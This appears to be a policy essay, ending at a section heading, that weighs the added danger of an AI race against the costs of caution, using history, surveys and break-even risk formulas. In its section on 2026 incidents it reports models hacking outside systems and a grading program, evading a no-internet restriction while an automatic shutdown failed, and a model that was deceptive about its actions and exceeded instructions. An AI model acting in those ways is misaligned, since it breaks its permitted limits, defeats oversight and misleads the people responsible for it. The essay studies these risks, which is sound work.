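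Early in 1942, the German army concluded that an atomic bomb would take too long to affect the war, and it gave up control of the project. The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, grew enormously over the same period.

| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate spending | $2 billion | $2 million |
| First self-sustaining nuclear reaction | December 1942 | Never |
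| First bomb test | July 1945 | Never |

The United States spent about a thousand times as much on building an atomic bomb as Germany, the rival it feared. In November 1944, an Allied intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was not close to having a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project soon afterwards because its original purpose had gone, but almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test, and the United States used the bomb against Japan, which had never been a serious competitor in building one.

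Racing was defensible in 1942, when the Allies could not rule out a German bomb and the possible loss was great. The German threat does much less to justify the Manhattan Project's pace after November 1944. By then the project had other aims, including ending the war with Japan and strengthening the American position against the Soviet Union. An AI race could outlive its original justification in the same way, because thousands of people and a great deal of money would already be committed to it. Governments should therefore decide in advance what evidence about the rival would make them slow down.

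### Who benefits from the story of a race

Officials in 1958 at least knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build missiles. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, describes how many American policymakers came to believe, after the release of ChatGPT in 2022, that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate permanently. Together, these beliefs made a long technological rivalry look like a contest that the United States had to win, almost regardless of the consequences. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence of China running such a race, and that American policies based on the assumption that it was could push it into one.

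Technology companies had cited the Chinese threat before to argue against regulation. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in 2018, a photographer photographed notes advising him to say that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that the AI race would be effectively over if Chinese developers could train on any data while copyright law denied American companies the same freedom. OpenAI had a direct financial interest in that freedom.

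The story of an AI race has also affected safety policy. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, note that soon after taking office, President Trump cancelled an order requiring basic safety reports from AI companies, and that his action plan for winning the race called for removing barriers to innovation. They argue that the supposed race isn't worth running.

Companies' interests don't fully explain the story's success. Officials in the Biden administration had their own reasons to worry about Chinese military power, and China's government set a public goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The leaders who asked for a slower pace in 2026 proposed something that could reduce their own sales, although it might also protect large companies from new competitors. Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, describes two barely controlled races, one between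 a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. An American company may be hurrying mainly because it fears another American company. If so, the country would lose less from the companies slowing down together than the company's lobbyists suggest.

### Dismissing a real change

Officials can also miss a change of rank until after it has happened. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, the CIA reported that the country would most probably have one by the middle of 1953. American leaders had counted on several more years of monopoly. Within months of learning about the test, President Truman decided to develop the far more powerful hydrogen bomb.

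Pavel and colleagues quote the strategist Thomas Schelling's warning that planners tend to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. This error is easy to make with AI because nobody has seen a country use AGI, and because previous predictions about AI have often been wrong. But AI's abilities have recently changed faster than most governments review their policies. An adviser who classified automated research in February 2026, before Claude led much of Anthropic's AI research, and didn't revisit it until 2027 would be relying on badly outdated evidence.

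AI could change the ranking of the great powers even if China isn't racing. The United States became the world's largest economy without a declared race against Britain. China could gain rank through widespread adoption of ordinary AI even if its government never tried to build AGI, and the United States could lose rank despite leading in frontier models.

Several signs suggest that someone is overstating a stake:

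- They describe what the rival could build but offer little evidence about what it is building.
- They speak of winning, dominance or defeat without naming what the loser would lose.
- They move from second place to foreign rule without explaining how the rival would overcome nuclear deterrence.
- The most alarming estimates come from people whose budgets or profits depend on them.
- No discovery about the rival would persuade them to slow down.

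Other signs suggest that someone is understating it:

- They judge AI by models that are a year old.
- They assume that businesses and armies will adopt AI as slowly as they adopted electricity, without considering how much of the work AI could do itself.
- They examine each capability alone, though a leader might gain several at once.
- They treat a false alarm from the past, such as the missile gap, as proof that the present one is false.
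- They call a loss unlikely and stop there, even though it would be permanent.

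## Estimating what racing adds to the danger and what caution costs

An adviser who has classified the stake also needs to estimate how much racing raises the chance of catastrophe and how much caution raises the chance of falling behind. Each estimate is the difference in risk between the two policies. Suppose the chance of losing control of AI is 12% if the United States races and 9% if it is cautious, while the chance that China takes the lead is 8% with racing and 13% with caution. Racing then adds three percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, and caution adds five points to the risk of falling behind.

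People often argue from the totals rather than the differences. Opponents of racing may cite the 12%, most of which would remain without a race, while supporters may cite the 13%, less than half of which racing would remove. The differences depend on what "caution" means, because a two-week pause and a five-year moratorium would have very different effects.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, identify three dangers of racing: a rival may pull ahead, the race may start a war, and people may lose control of AI. They point out that at most one country can win, and it might not be the United States. Like Ó hÉigeartaigh, they think American haste could push China into a race it doesn't yet seem to have joined, and so raise the risk that China overtakes the United States.

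### How likely researchers think loss of control is

The best-known survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) by Katja Grace and colleagues. In autumn 2023, they questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. One group estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5% and the mean about 16%. Another group estimated the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Their median was 10% and their mean about 19%.

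Those answers are inconsistent, because failure to control AI is only one way AI could cause such an outcome. Changing the wording moved the median by five points, which is more than racing adds in the example above. Only about 15% of the researchers invited took part, and being good at building AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects. The survey also predates the models that now do much of the leading laboratories' research.

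Rendall and colleagues cite another result from the survey, that 40% of respondents saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. People might still be able to stop such an AI, so this result is weaker than it may sound. They also quote Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that such systems pose a large existential risk or that they pose none.

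Some people at AI labs are more worried. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10%, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). The Center for AI Safety reported that he meant within a decade and considered current models low-risk. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying the industry was gambling with people's lives.

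These are all statements about total risk. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, comes closer to estimating the difference. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to improve alignment (making AI behave as people intend). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that making the risk very small would take many years. A delay of a year or two could be valuable if Amodei is right, but it would leave most of the danger in place if Lifland is.

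### The incidents of 2026

On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Amodei describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program grading them. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

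Three other companies then disclosed similar cases, listed in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, and it later disclosed a fourth incident. Meta's model attacked another company after a contractor mistakenly gave the model internet access during a test. Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May by guessing passwords or finding them in public files, but Google disclosed this only in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal.

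OpenAI had another failure on 20 September. It had asked a model to find obscure information without using the internet, but the model got round the restrictions, reached a public chatbot and sent it 18 requests for help. The automatic shutdown didn't work, so staff stopped the test by hand two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*.

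The incidents are good evidence that current models sometimes take harmful actions that nobody authorised, and that companies can't always contain or quickly notice them. They happened at four companies, so one laboratory's carelessness can't explain them all. Such behaviour may matter even if it is rare in each test. If each of Anthropic's first three cases came from a single run, the same rate would produce about 21 breaches in a million runs.

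But the incidents fall well short of loss of control as defined here, because people stopped the models and the damage was small. In several of the tests, the models were also asked to hack and had been told that their targets were simulated. Anthropic still judged its models' behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that the targets were real.

The incidents also don't show how much of the danger comes from haste. Measuring that would require comparing these models with similar ones developed more slowly. Infobae reports that Amodei partly blames his company's incidents on poor filtering of faulty training environments. More time might have prevented that mistake, though developers make mistakes on slow projects too.

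### How haste could make AI less safe

The simplest way racing adds danger is by reducing testing. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage reports that outside testers typically got between a few days and a few weeks with a new model in 2025, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Better procedures could explain some of the change, but Brundage replies that companies would then have been fixing more known problems before release, which he says they weren't. OpenAI, for example, had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. This is reasonable evidence that competition shortened testing, but weaker evidence of how much the shorter testing added to catastrophic risk.

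The evidence that security takes time is stronger. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said that stricter security in its research systems had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company in a hurry has a reason to avoid those delays. Brundage cites an earlier RAND finding that the leading companies were years away from reliably stopping sophisticated state hackers. Weak security can also defeat the purpose of racing, because a rival can gain the lead by stealing a model instead of building one.

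Haste can do harm in a third way, through early deployment, but the record is mixed. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra within about a month of its predecessor, then cancelled it. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's account that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and sometimes went beyond its instructions without asking. The schedule shows that companies are under pressure to release models quickly, but they can resist that pressure, as OpenAI did here.

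Companies may find it harder to maintain their safeguards if their rivals don't. Brundage notes that in 2025 the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said that the company might relax its safeguards if others did. This is direct evidence that competition can weaken safety, although these companies compete mainly with one another. Ending the rivalry with China would leave much of that pressure in place, so the contest between countries doesn't explain all of the haste.

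Aschenbrenner drew the opposite conclusion from the danger of misalignment, arguing in 2024 that the United States should build a large lead so that it could use part of it for safety work when the most dangerous stage arrived. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China won't attack first and Washington will choose to use the lead for safety. His argument does show that racing early and slowing down later might be safer than never having a lead, but only if the government decides in advance when to slow down.

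A country's caution also has limited effect if others remain reckless. If American and Chinese developers each have an independent 5% chance of losing control, the chance that at least one does is about 9.8%. If American caution cut the American figure to 3%, the combined chance would fall only to 7.9%. If American researchers also published methods that cut China's figure to 3%, the combined chance would fall to 5.9%. Rendall and colleagues cite a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

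### What racing does to the chance of war

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines which conditions could lead a state to attack a rival over AGI. According to the newsletter Import AI, the danger depends heavily on what leaders believe about AI. By telling leaders how powerful AI might become, advisers would help them prepare but could also make them more willing to attack.

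An attack seems unlikely. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear power over a technology that many politicians still regard as science fiction. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's AI would also be unreliable, and there is no obvious point in the rival's progress at which to attack.

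Still, the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk if it could see that its rival's AI was improving itself explosively. They add that a race would make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

Brundage also worries about a "flash war", in which automated military systems react to each other and escalate before people understand what is happening. He compares it to the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Racing would increase this danger if it led armed forces to automate decisions sooner, but a government could develop advanced AI quickly and still keep people in charge of its weapons.

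Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when states can't tell how capable their rivals are. Much of a country's progress in AI is hidden in code and data, so it can't be counted from satellites the way missiles can. She compares this period with the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She disagrees that speed is the main problem, since faster development would shorten the dangerous period, and AGI might then help governments predict how a rival would interpret their actions.

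Her argument depends on how much racing raises the danger each year. Suppose the chance of war is 1% a year and AGI is 20 years away. The total risk before it arrives is about 18%. If racing cut the wait to five years and the annual risk stayed the same, the total would fall to about 5%. Racing would lose its advantage if it roughly quadrupled the annual risk.

Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it is much closer, racing would save less time. If AGI would arrive in four years with caution and three with racing, racing would reduce the total risk of war only if it raised the annual chance by less than a third, for example from 1% to no more than about 1.3%. Kreps also assumed that governments could see enough of each other's progress to know how they compared, but a race gives them more reason to hide it. Her argument supports sharing information about AI more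 than it supports racing.

### What the pauses of 2026 cost

Several companies slowed some of their work in 2026, which provides at least some evidence about the price of caution.

| Measure | Length | What stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos | February to June | General release |
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on models meant for release |
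| OpenAI's September pause | 20 September to 1 October | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanent | Release of that model |
| Anthropic delays its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Pretraining, the first main stage of training |

None of these was a complete stop. After the August pause, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold but continued with smaller ones, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Anthropic argued at the time that its safeguards made such a pause unnecessary, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. Anthropic announced its own delay in November.

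Amodei called the six-week delay in pretraining "substantial" because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and rarely lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). But Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks that is a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining is paused.

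Anthropic is also trying a 14-day waiting period before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The wait restarts with each new model, but researchers can keep working with the previous one, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls 14 days absurdly short. He compares the policy to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 85 kilometres an hour instead of 90, when the driver should stop.

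#### From a delay to a chance of falling behind

A three-day delay is trivial compared with an American lead of six or seven months, but a 126-day delay is serious. A simple calculation turns such delays into the two differences an adviser needs. Suppose the chance of losing control is 10%, and extra time halves it either every year, as an optimist about safety research might expect, or every five years. Suppose also that the American lead when it matters is normally distributed, with a mean of 6.5 months and a standard deviation of three months, and that China doesn't slow down.

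| Delay to all American AI | Fall in the risk of losing control, if a year halves it | Fall if five years halve it | Rise in the chance that China leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.06 points | 0.01 points | 0.1 points |
| 37 days | 0.7 points | 0.1 points | 2.4 points |
| 126 days | 2.1 points | 0.5 points | 20 points |
| 1 year | 5.0 points | 1.3 points | 95 points |

The risk of falling behind rises slowly at first, then very quickly as the delay approaches the length of the lead. Under these assumptions, the extra year that Amodei wants would almost certainly put China ahead, unless China slowed down too. But a point in the last column is much less serious than a point in the middle ones, because a country can fall behind in AI models without losing its rank, let alone its independence.

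The table probably overstates how much a country loses by being cautious. Chinese laboratories learn a great deal from American models, so slower American progress would slow them as well. A delay at one company also does little to set the country back if another American company is just as advanced, though the company itself may lose much more. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei said that Anthropic had probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead by holding back Mythos.

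The table also leaves out safety work that doesn't depend on delay. Anthropic is using its six weeks to move technical staff to security and alignment and to protect its model weights better, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. That could reduce the danger by much more than three extra days would, and better protection against theft would help preserve the American lead. Other precautions use computing power instead of time. OpenAI's monitoring needs about 20% more computing power than the monitored models use alone. Even if American companies needed that much extra for all their AI work, a nine-to-one advantage in compute over China would shrink only to 7.5 to one.

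The evidence from the pauses is still limited. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check when the company originally planned to begin training. The estimates of two to three days and 37 days come from versions of one group's model, so their agreement adds little evidence. Lifland stresses that his figures for the waiting periods are medians of wide distributions.

### How to record a range

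An adviser should estimate each difference between racing and caution directly, because most of the uncertainty is about how dangerous AI is in general, which affects both policies alike. Suppose the chance of losing control is between 5% and 20% with racing, and between 4.8% and 16.8% with a three-month slowdown. Subtracting opposite ends of these ranges would misleadingly suggest that racing changes the risk by anything from −12 to +15 percentage points. It is better to estimate the total risk with racing and then the share of it that the slowdown would remove.

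The table below does this for a three-month slowdown by all American developers. The total risks reflect the survey's medians of 5% and 10% and its highest mean, nearly 20%. The shares come from assuming that the risk halves with every extra five years, two years or one year. The last row uses an average American lead of nine, 6.5 or four months, with the same spread as before.

| Estimate | Low | Central | High |
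|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk of losing control with racing | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Share that the slowdown would remove | 3% | 8% | 16% |
| Risk that racing adds | 0.2 points | 0.8 points | 3.2 points |
| Rise in the chance that China leads | 2 points | 11 points | 28 points |

The highest figure for added risk is about 19 times the lowest, even though the total risks differ only fourfold. Most of the disagreement in this example is about how much the extra time would help, so evidence about the pace of safety research would be more useful than another survey about extinction. The adviser should record the assumption and the date of the evidence behind each figure, and keep the high and low cases separate instead of averaging them. Experts disagree even about whether speed raises or lowers the risk of war, so the adviser should record both views and test the decision under each. Leaving war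 out would assume that speed has no effect on it, which neither Brundage nor Kreps believes.

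## How much added risk a stake can justify

An adviser who has estimated how much danger racing adds and how much the state would lose by being cautious still has to weigh the two against each other. The simplest way is to compare the average outcome of each policy, assuming the rival behaves the same in both cases.

### The break-even risk

Suppose a state's situation is worth 1 if it keeps its rank, 1 − L if it loses its rank, and −c if there is a catastrophe. L is the share of the state's value that depends on the stake, so a survival stake has an L of 1. The chance of losing rank is q₀ with caution and q₁ with racing, and racing brings a catastrophe with probability r. If caution carries no risk of catastrophe, the average values are

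Caution: 1 − q₀L

Racing: (1 − r)(1 − q₁L) − rc

The two are equal when

r = L(q₀ − q₁) / (1 − q₁L + c)

This is the break-even risk. Racing is a better policy than caution if its real risk is below this level. The table assumes a 50% chance of losing the stake with caution and 30% with racing. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for the United States or China.

| Stake | L | Break-even risk if c = 0 | Break-even risk if c = 9 |
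|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.01 | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Rank | 0.2 | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| Survival | 1 | 29% | 2.1% |

A cautious state keeps its independence half the time. If racing carries a 29% risk of catastrophe, a racing state has a 71% chance of avoiding catastrophe and then a 70% chance of staying independent, which also comes to about half.

Caution usually carries some risk of catastrophe too. If that risk is 5%, the rank stake with c = 0 justifies a total risk of about 9%, still only four points more. If it is 30%, the same stake justifies only three points more, because the state is less likely to survive to benefit from its rank. A higher existing risk therefore slightly weakens the case for haste, although people sometimes argue that AI is already so dangerous that a little more haste hardly matters.

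#### Which input matters most

L usually affects the answer most, because it is a hundred times larger for a survival stake than for a marginal one. The gap between q₀ and q₁ affects the answer in the same proportion, and 20 points is a very large gap. In the earlier calculation about delays, all American AI had to halt for 126 days to raise even China's chance of leading in AI models by that much. If caution raised the chance of losing rank by two points instead of 20, the rank stake would justify a risk of 0.4%, not 4.3%.

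The levels of q₀ and q₁ matter much less, except when survival is at stake. If they were 90% and 70%, the break-even risk would rise only to 4.7% for rank but to 67% for survival, because a state that will probably lose its independence anyway has little left to protect.

L and c are hard to estimate separately, but an adviser can replace both with one question: what is the highest chance of catastrophe the government would accept to avoid a certain loss of rank? Call the answer k. It equals L/(1 + c), and the formula becomes

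r = k(q₀ − q₁) / (1 − q₁k)

The 4.3% figure therefore depends on a k of 0.2, which describes a government that would accept a one-in-five chance of catastrophe to avoid dropping a place. If the catastrophe is human extinction, few voters would agree to that. For a government that would accept a chance of one in 1,000, the break-even risk is 0.02%.

### Whether conquest and extinction can share a scale

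With L = 1 and c = 0, the formula treats conquest and extinction as equally bad. The philosophers Bertrand Russell and Sidney Hook debated nearly the same comparison in 1958. Russell thought that communist rule over the whole world would be better than a nuclear war that killed everyone, because tyranny, unlike extinction, is temporary. Hook replied that survival was not worth every sacrifice, and that a country that announced it would rather submit than fight would soon face demands to submit.

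Conquered nations such as Poland have recovered their independence, which supports one of Russell's points. Supporters of racing can answer that a dictatorship with superintelligent AI might never fall. That is possible, but it would require a decisive strategic advantage, for which there is little evidence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that extinction may be much worse than a rival's domination, though they leave this out of their main argument against racing.

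Some people reject the shared scale and say no benefit to a state could justify risking everyone's lives. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a growing effort to set "red lines" for AI, which draws on arms control, humanitarian law and the ethics of absolute constraints. A literal ban on any added risk would be unworkable. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that even crossing a street has some minute chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe. A red line therefore needs a probability threshold as well as a forbidden outcome. In a crisis, a red line can still be more useful than a calculation, because a frightened government could easily persuade itself that L is close to 1.

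### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Economists compare income with lives by studying how much people pay to avoid small risks of death. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones used this method to ask how much extinction risk faster growth would justify. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year.

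In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in each year of use. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

δ × v < g

where δ is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the growth rate, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Today v is about 6, so the cost is 6% and the benefit is 10%. As people get richer, v rises, because they have better lives to lose and less need of extra money. They should stop using the AI when v reaches 10.

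How soon v reaches 10 depends on γ, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists also use for risk aversion. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount, and v reaches 10 only after 40 years. By then, people consume 55 times as much as they do now, and the total risk of extinction is about one in three. If γ is 2, people should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%. If γ is 3, the total risk by the time they should stop is about 2%.

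The result is also very sensitive to the yearly risk. If the risk is 2% instead of 1%, the loss in the first year is 12% while the benefit is still 10%, so people should not use the AI at all, whatever their γ. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

In a second version of the model, people face a single risk when they adopt the AI. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

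| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is above 1, there is a limit to how good consumption can make a life, so even infinite wealth justifies only a little more risk than fast growth does. Longer lives justify much more risk. In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and extra years don't lose value as extra income does.

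Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. At γ = 2, it lowers the acceptable risk for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%, since extinction would destroy a more valuable future. But if AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk would rise to 91%, because so many future people would live longer.

#### What the model implies for racing

Jones compares having advanced AI with never having it. Racing only brings it sooner, so his figures are far too high to use as risk limits for a race. Which country leads also makes no difference in his model.

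About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually halve that number, each year's delay would lead to about 30 million more deaths, as many as a 0.4% chance of killing everyone would cause on average. Under the earlier assumptions about safety research, a year's delay would cut the risk of losing control by between 1.3 and 5 percentage points, so on average it would still save more lives than it lost. Jones's method treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. He accepts that many people consider the first much worse, and on their view the case for delay is stronger.

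His valuations also provide a check on L. With γ = 2, a permanent 10% cut in Americans' consumption would give an L of about 0.02, and the break-even risk with the same q₀ and q₁ would be about 0.4%. Lost income alone would give an L of 0.2 only if consumption fell permanently by 55%. Britain suffered no such fall when it lost first place. A government that gives rank an L of 0.2 must therefore believe that rank brings a great deal of security or status as well as income.

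### Harm to other countries and future people

The formula counts only what happens to the state that makes the decision. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States. If everyone's life counts equally and only Americans benefit from American rank, a catastrophe that kills everyone is about 24 times as bad as one that kills only Americans. That gives a c of 23, which cuts the break-even risk from 4.3% to 0.17% for rank and from 29% to 0.8% for survival. China has about 17% of the world's people, so its break-even risk for rank would be about 0.7%.

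These figures leave out people in other countries, such as Taiwan and Japan, who could lose a lot if China dominated Asia. But if China gained exactly what the United States lost, the world as a whole would lose nothing, and preventing that outcome would justify no added risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore distinguish the claim that racing is in a country's interest from the claim that it is morally right. Someone who counts everyone's interests can defend the moral claim only by showing that the country's victory would be much better for the world than its rival's.

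Counting future people makes the limits far stricter. The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, imagined ten billion people living on Earth at any time for the next billion years. If each lived 100 years, there would be 10¹⁷ future lives, ten million times the number of people alive now. With a c of that size, a rank stake would justify a risk of about four in a billion.

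Such large numbers make some people distrust the whole calculation. Häggström sympathizes with concern about the distant future but now considers it an impractical detour, because the danger to people already alive is reason enough to act. A permanent dictatorship would also harm future generations, so counting them raises L as well as c. But counting them doesn't strengthen the case for racing when the stake is only rank, since few people in a thousand years will care which country came first in the 2030s.

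### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

A state that waits can often still race later, but extinction is permanent. The break-even formula doesn't account for this difference because it treats the decision as a one-time choice.

Suppose the added risk of racing is either zero or 8%, with equal probability, and tests over the next six months would show which. The average is 4%, just under the break-even risk of 4.3% for a rank stake. Racing immediately is worth 0.902 and permanent caution 0.900, so racing looks slightly better. The state could instead wait for the tests and race only if the risk is zero. If starting late raises its chance of losing rank from 30% to 35%, waiting is worth 0.915. Waiting would still be better than racing immediately if starting late raised that chance to 47%, which would remove most of the benefit of racing.

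The example depends on learning something useful while waiting. A pause with no safety research or testing would give up part of the lead for nothing. Waiting is also worth less if the rival could use the delay to gain a permanent advantage. Jones observes that delay may be the best choice while the risk can still be reduced, and that calculations like his apply once people can no longer reduce it.

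The acceptable level of risk may also depend on whether the harm can be reversed. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the board of a centralised AGI project might tolerate less risk of irreversible loss of control than of power becoming concentrated in a few hands. People have sometimes overthrown governments that held too much power, but they might be unable to regain control from a superintelligence.

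#### Repeated risks

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept in exchange for advanced AI. His own is 2%, partly because he hopes AI would protect people from other threats. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If 35 successive models each had a 2% chance of killing everyone, extinction would be more likely than not.

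A break-even risk has to cover the whole race. If a government decides that keeping its rank justifies an added risk of 4.3%, and it expects to build ten generations of models before the race is settled, it can accept only about 0.43% for each generation. If it allowed 4.3% for each generation instead, it could take up to ten times as much risk as it intended.

### Who may consent

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he should jump a rising drawbridge, which would save them five minutes at a 1% risk of killing them all. Unlike the driver, AI companies have asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

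Medicine requires a patient's informed consent, but this rule is hard to extend to a whole population. If every person could veto a project, hardly any large project would go ahead. Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's view that people's agreement isn't informed consent if they can't opt out. Häggström instead proposes democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He wrote in August 2025 that no country had this kind of consent.

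Through elections, American voters can accept a risk for themselves but not for people in other countries. Chinese leaders have even less authority to accept a risk on others' behalf, because they don't face competitive elections at home. An agreement among many governments would come closer to consent, though some of those governments don't represent their people either. The lack of consent is a strong objection to imposing a risk of extinction for the sake of rank. It doesn't prove that racing is always wrong, since a government defending its people from conquest may be justified in endangering others without asking them.

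### Risk limits in other fields

Regulators of dangerous industries set limits far below the break-even risks in the first table. Examples include the limits for British nuclear plants (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026), the American standard for meltdowns (*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*), the rules for British nuclear waste sites (Kent) and the standard for aircraft (*Bounding the Black Box*, 2026).

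| Hazard | Limit |
|---|---|
| Death from a British nuclear plant | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| Large core meltdown at an American reactor | Less than 1 in 10,000 years |
| Serious harm to the people most exposed to a British nuclear waste site | Below 1 in 100,000 a year, with further efforts until it is below 1 in a million |
| Catastrophic failure of an aircraft system | About 1 in a billion flight hours |

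A reactor that barely met the American standard would have about a 0.4% chance of a large meltdown over 40 years. The break-even risk when a state's rank is at stake is ten times higher, and the disaster would be far worse.

Kent used the rules for nuclear waste to work out a limit for the risk of extinction. The rules treat a yearly risk of more than one in a million as too high even when an accident would probably kill only about five people. Killing everyone would be about a billion times worse, so a consistent limit would be one in 10¹⁵ a year. Counting future people would lower it to one in 10²².

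Kent was responding to physicists' reassurances about a new particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State. One group calculated that the chance that it would destroy the Earth over ten years was below two in 100 million. Kent replied that with six billion people alive, a risk of that size would mean an average of 120 deaths, and that no government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. The group's estimate was only an upper bound, and the true risk was probably zero.

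Some officials at Brookhaven and at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, discussed an "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial risk if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, about one in a billion a year. Kent was unconvinced, arguing that an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not justify those deaths by pointing out that far more people die naturally. Every break-even risk in the first table is far above even the asteroid test's limit.

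These limits are a poor guide when a country's survival is at stake. If a regulator refuses a reactor, the country will get its electricity some other way, but a government that refuses to race might lose a war. The limits are much more relevant to marginal stakes, where the benefits are also mainly commercial, and they suggest that even 0.2% is far more than the public would accept.

Governments have set no comparable figure for AI. *Bounding the Black Box* finds that no major jurisdiction has publicly chosen an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) explains that laws in California and New York require companies to reduce catastrophic risks, defined as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The definition doesn't include an acceptable probability for such a catastrophe. Companies are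 often just as vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one leading developer's framework 0% on quantifying its risk tolerance.

### Compton's three in a million

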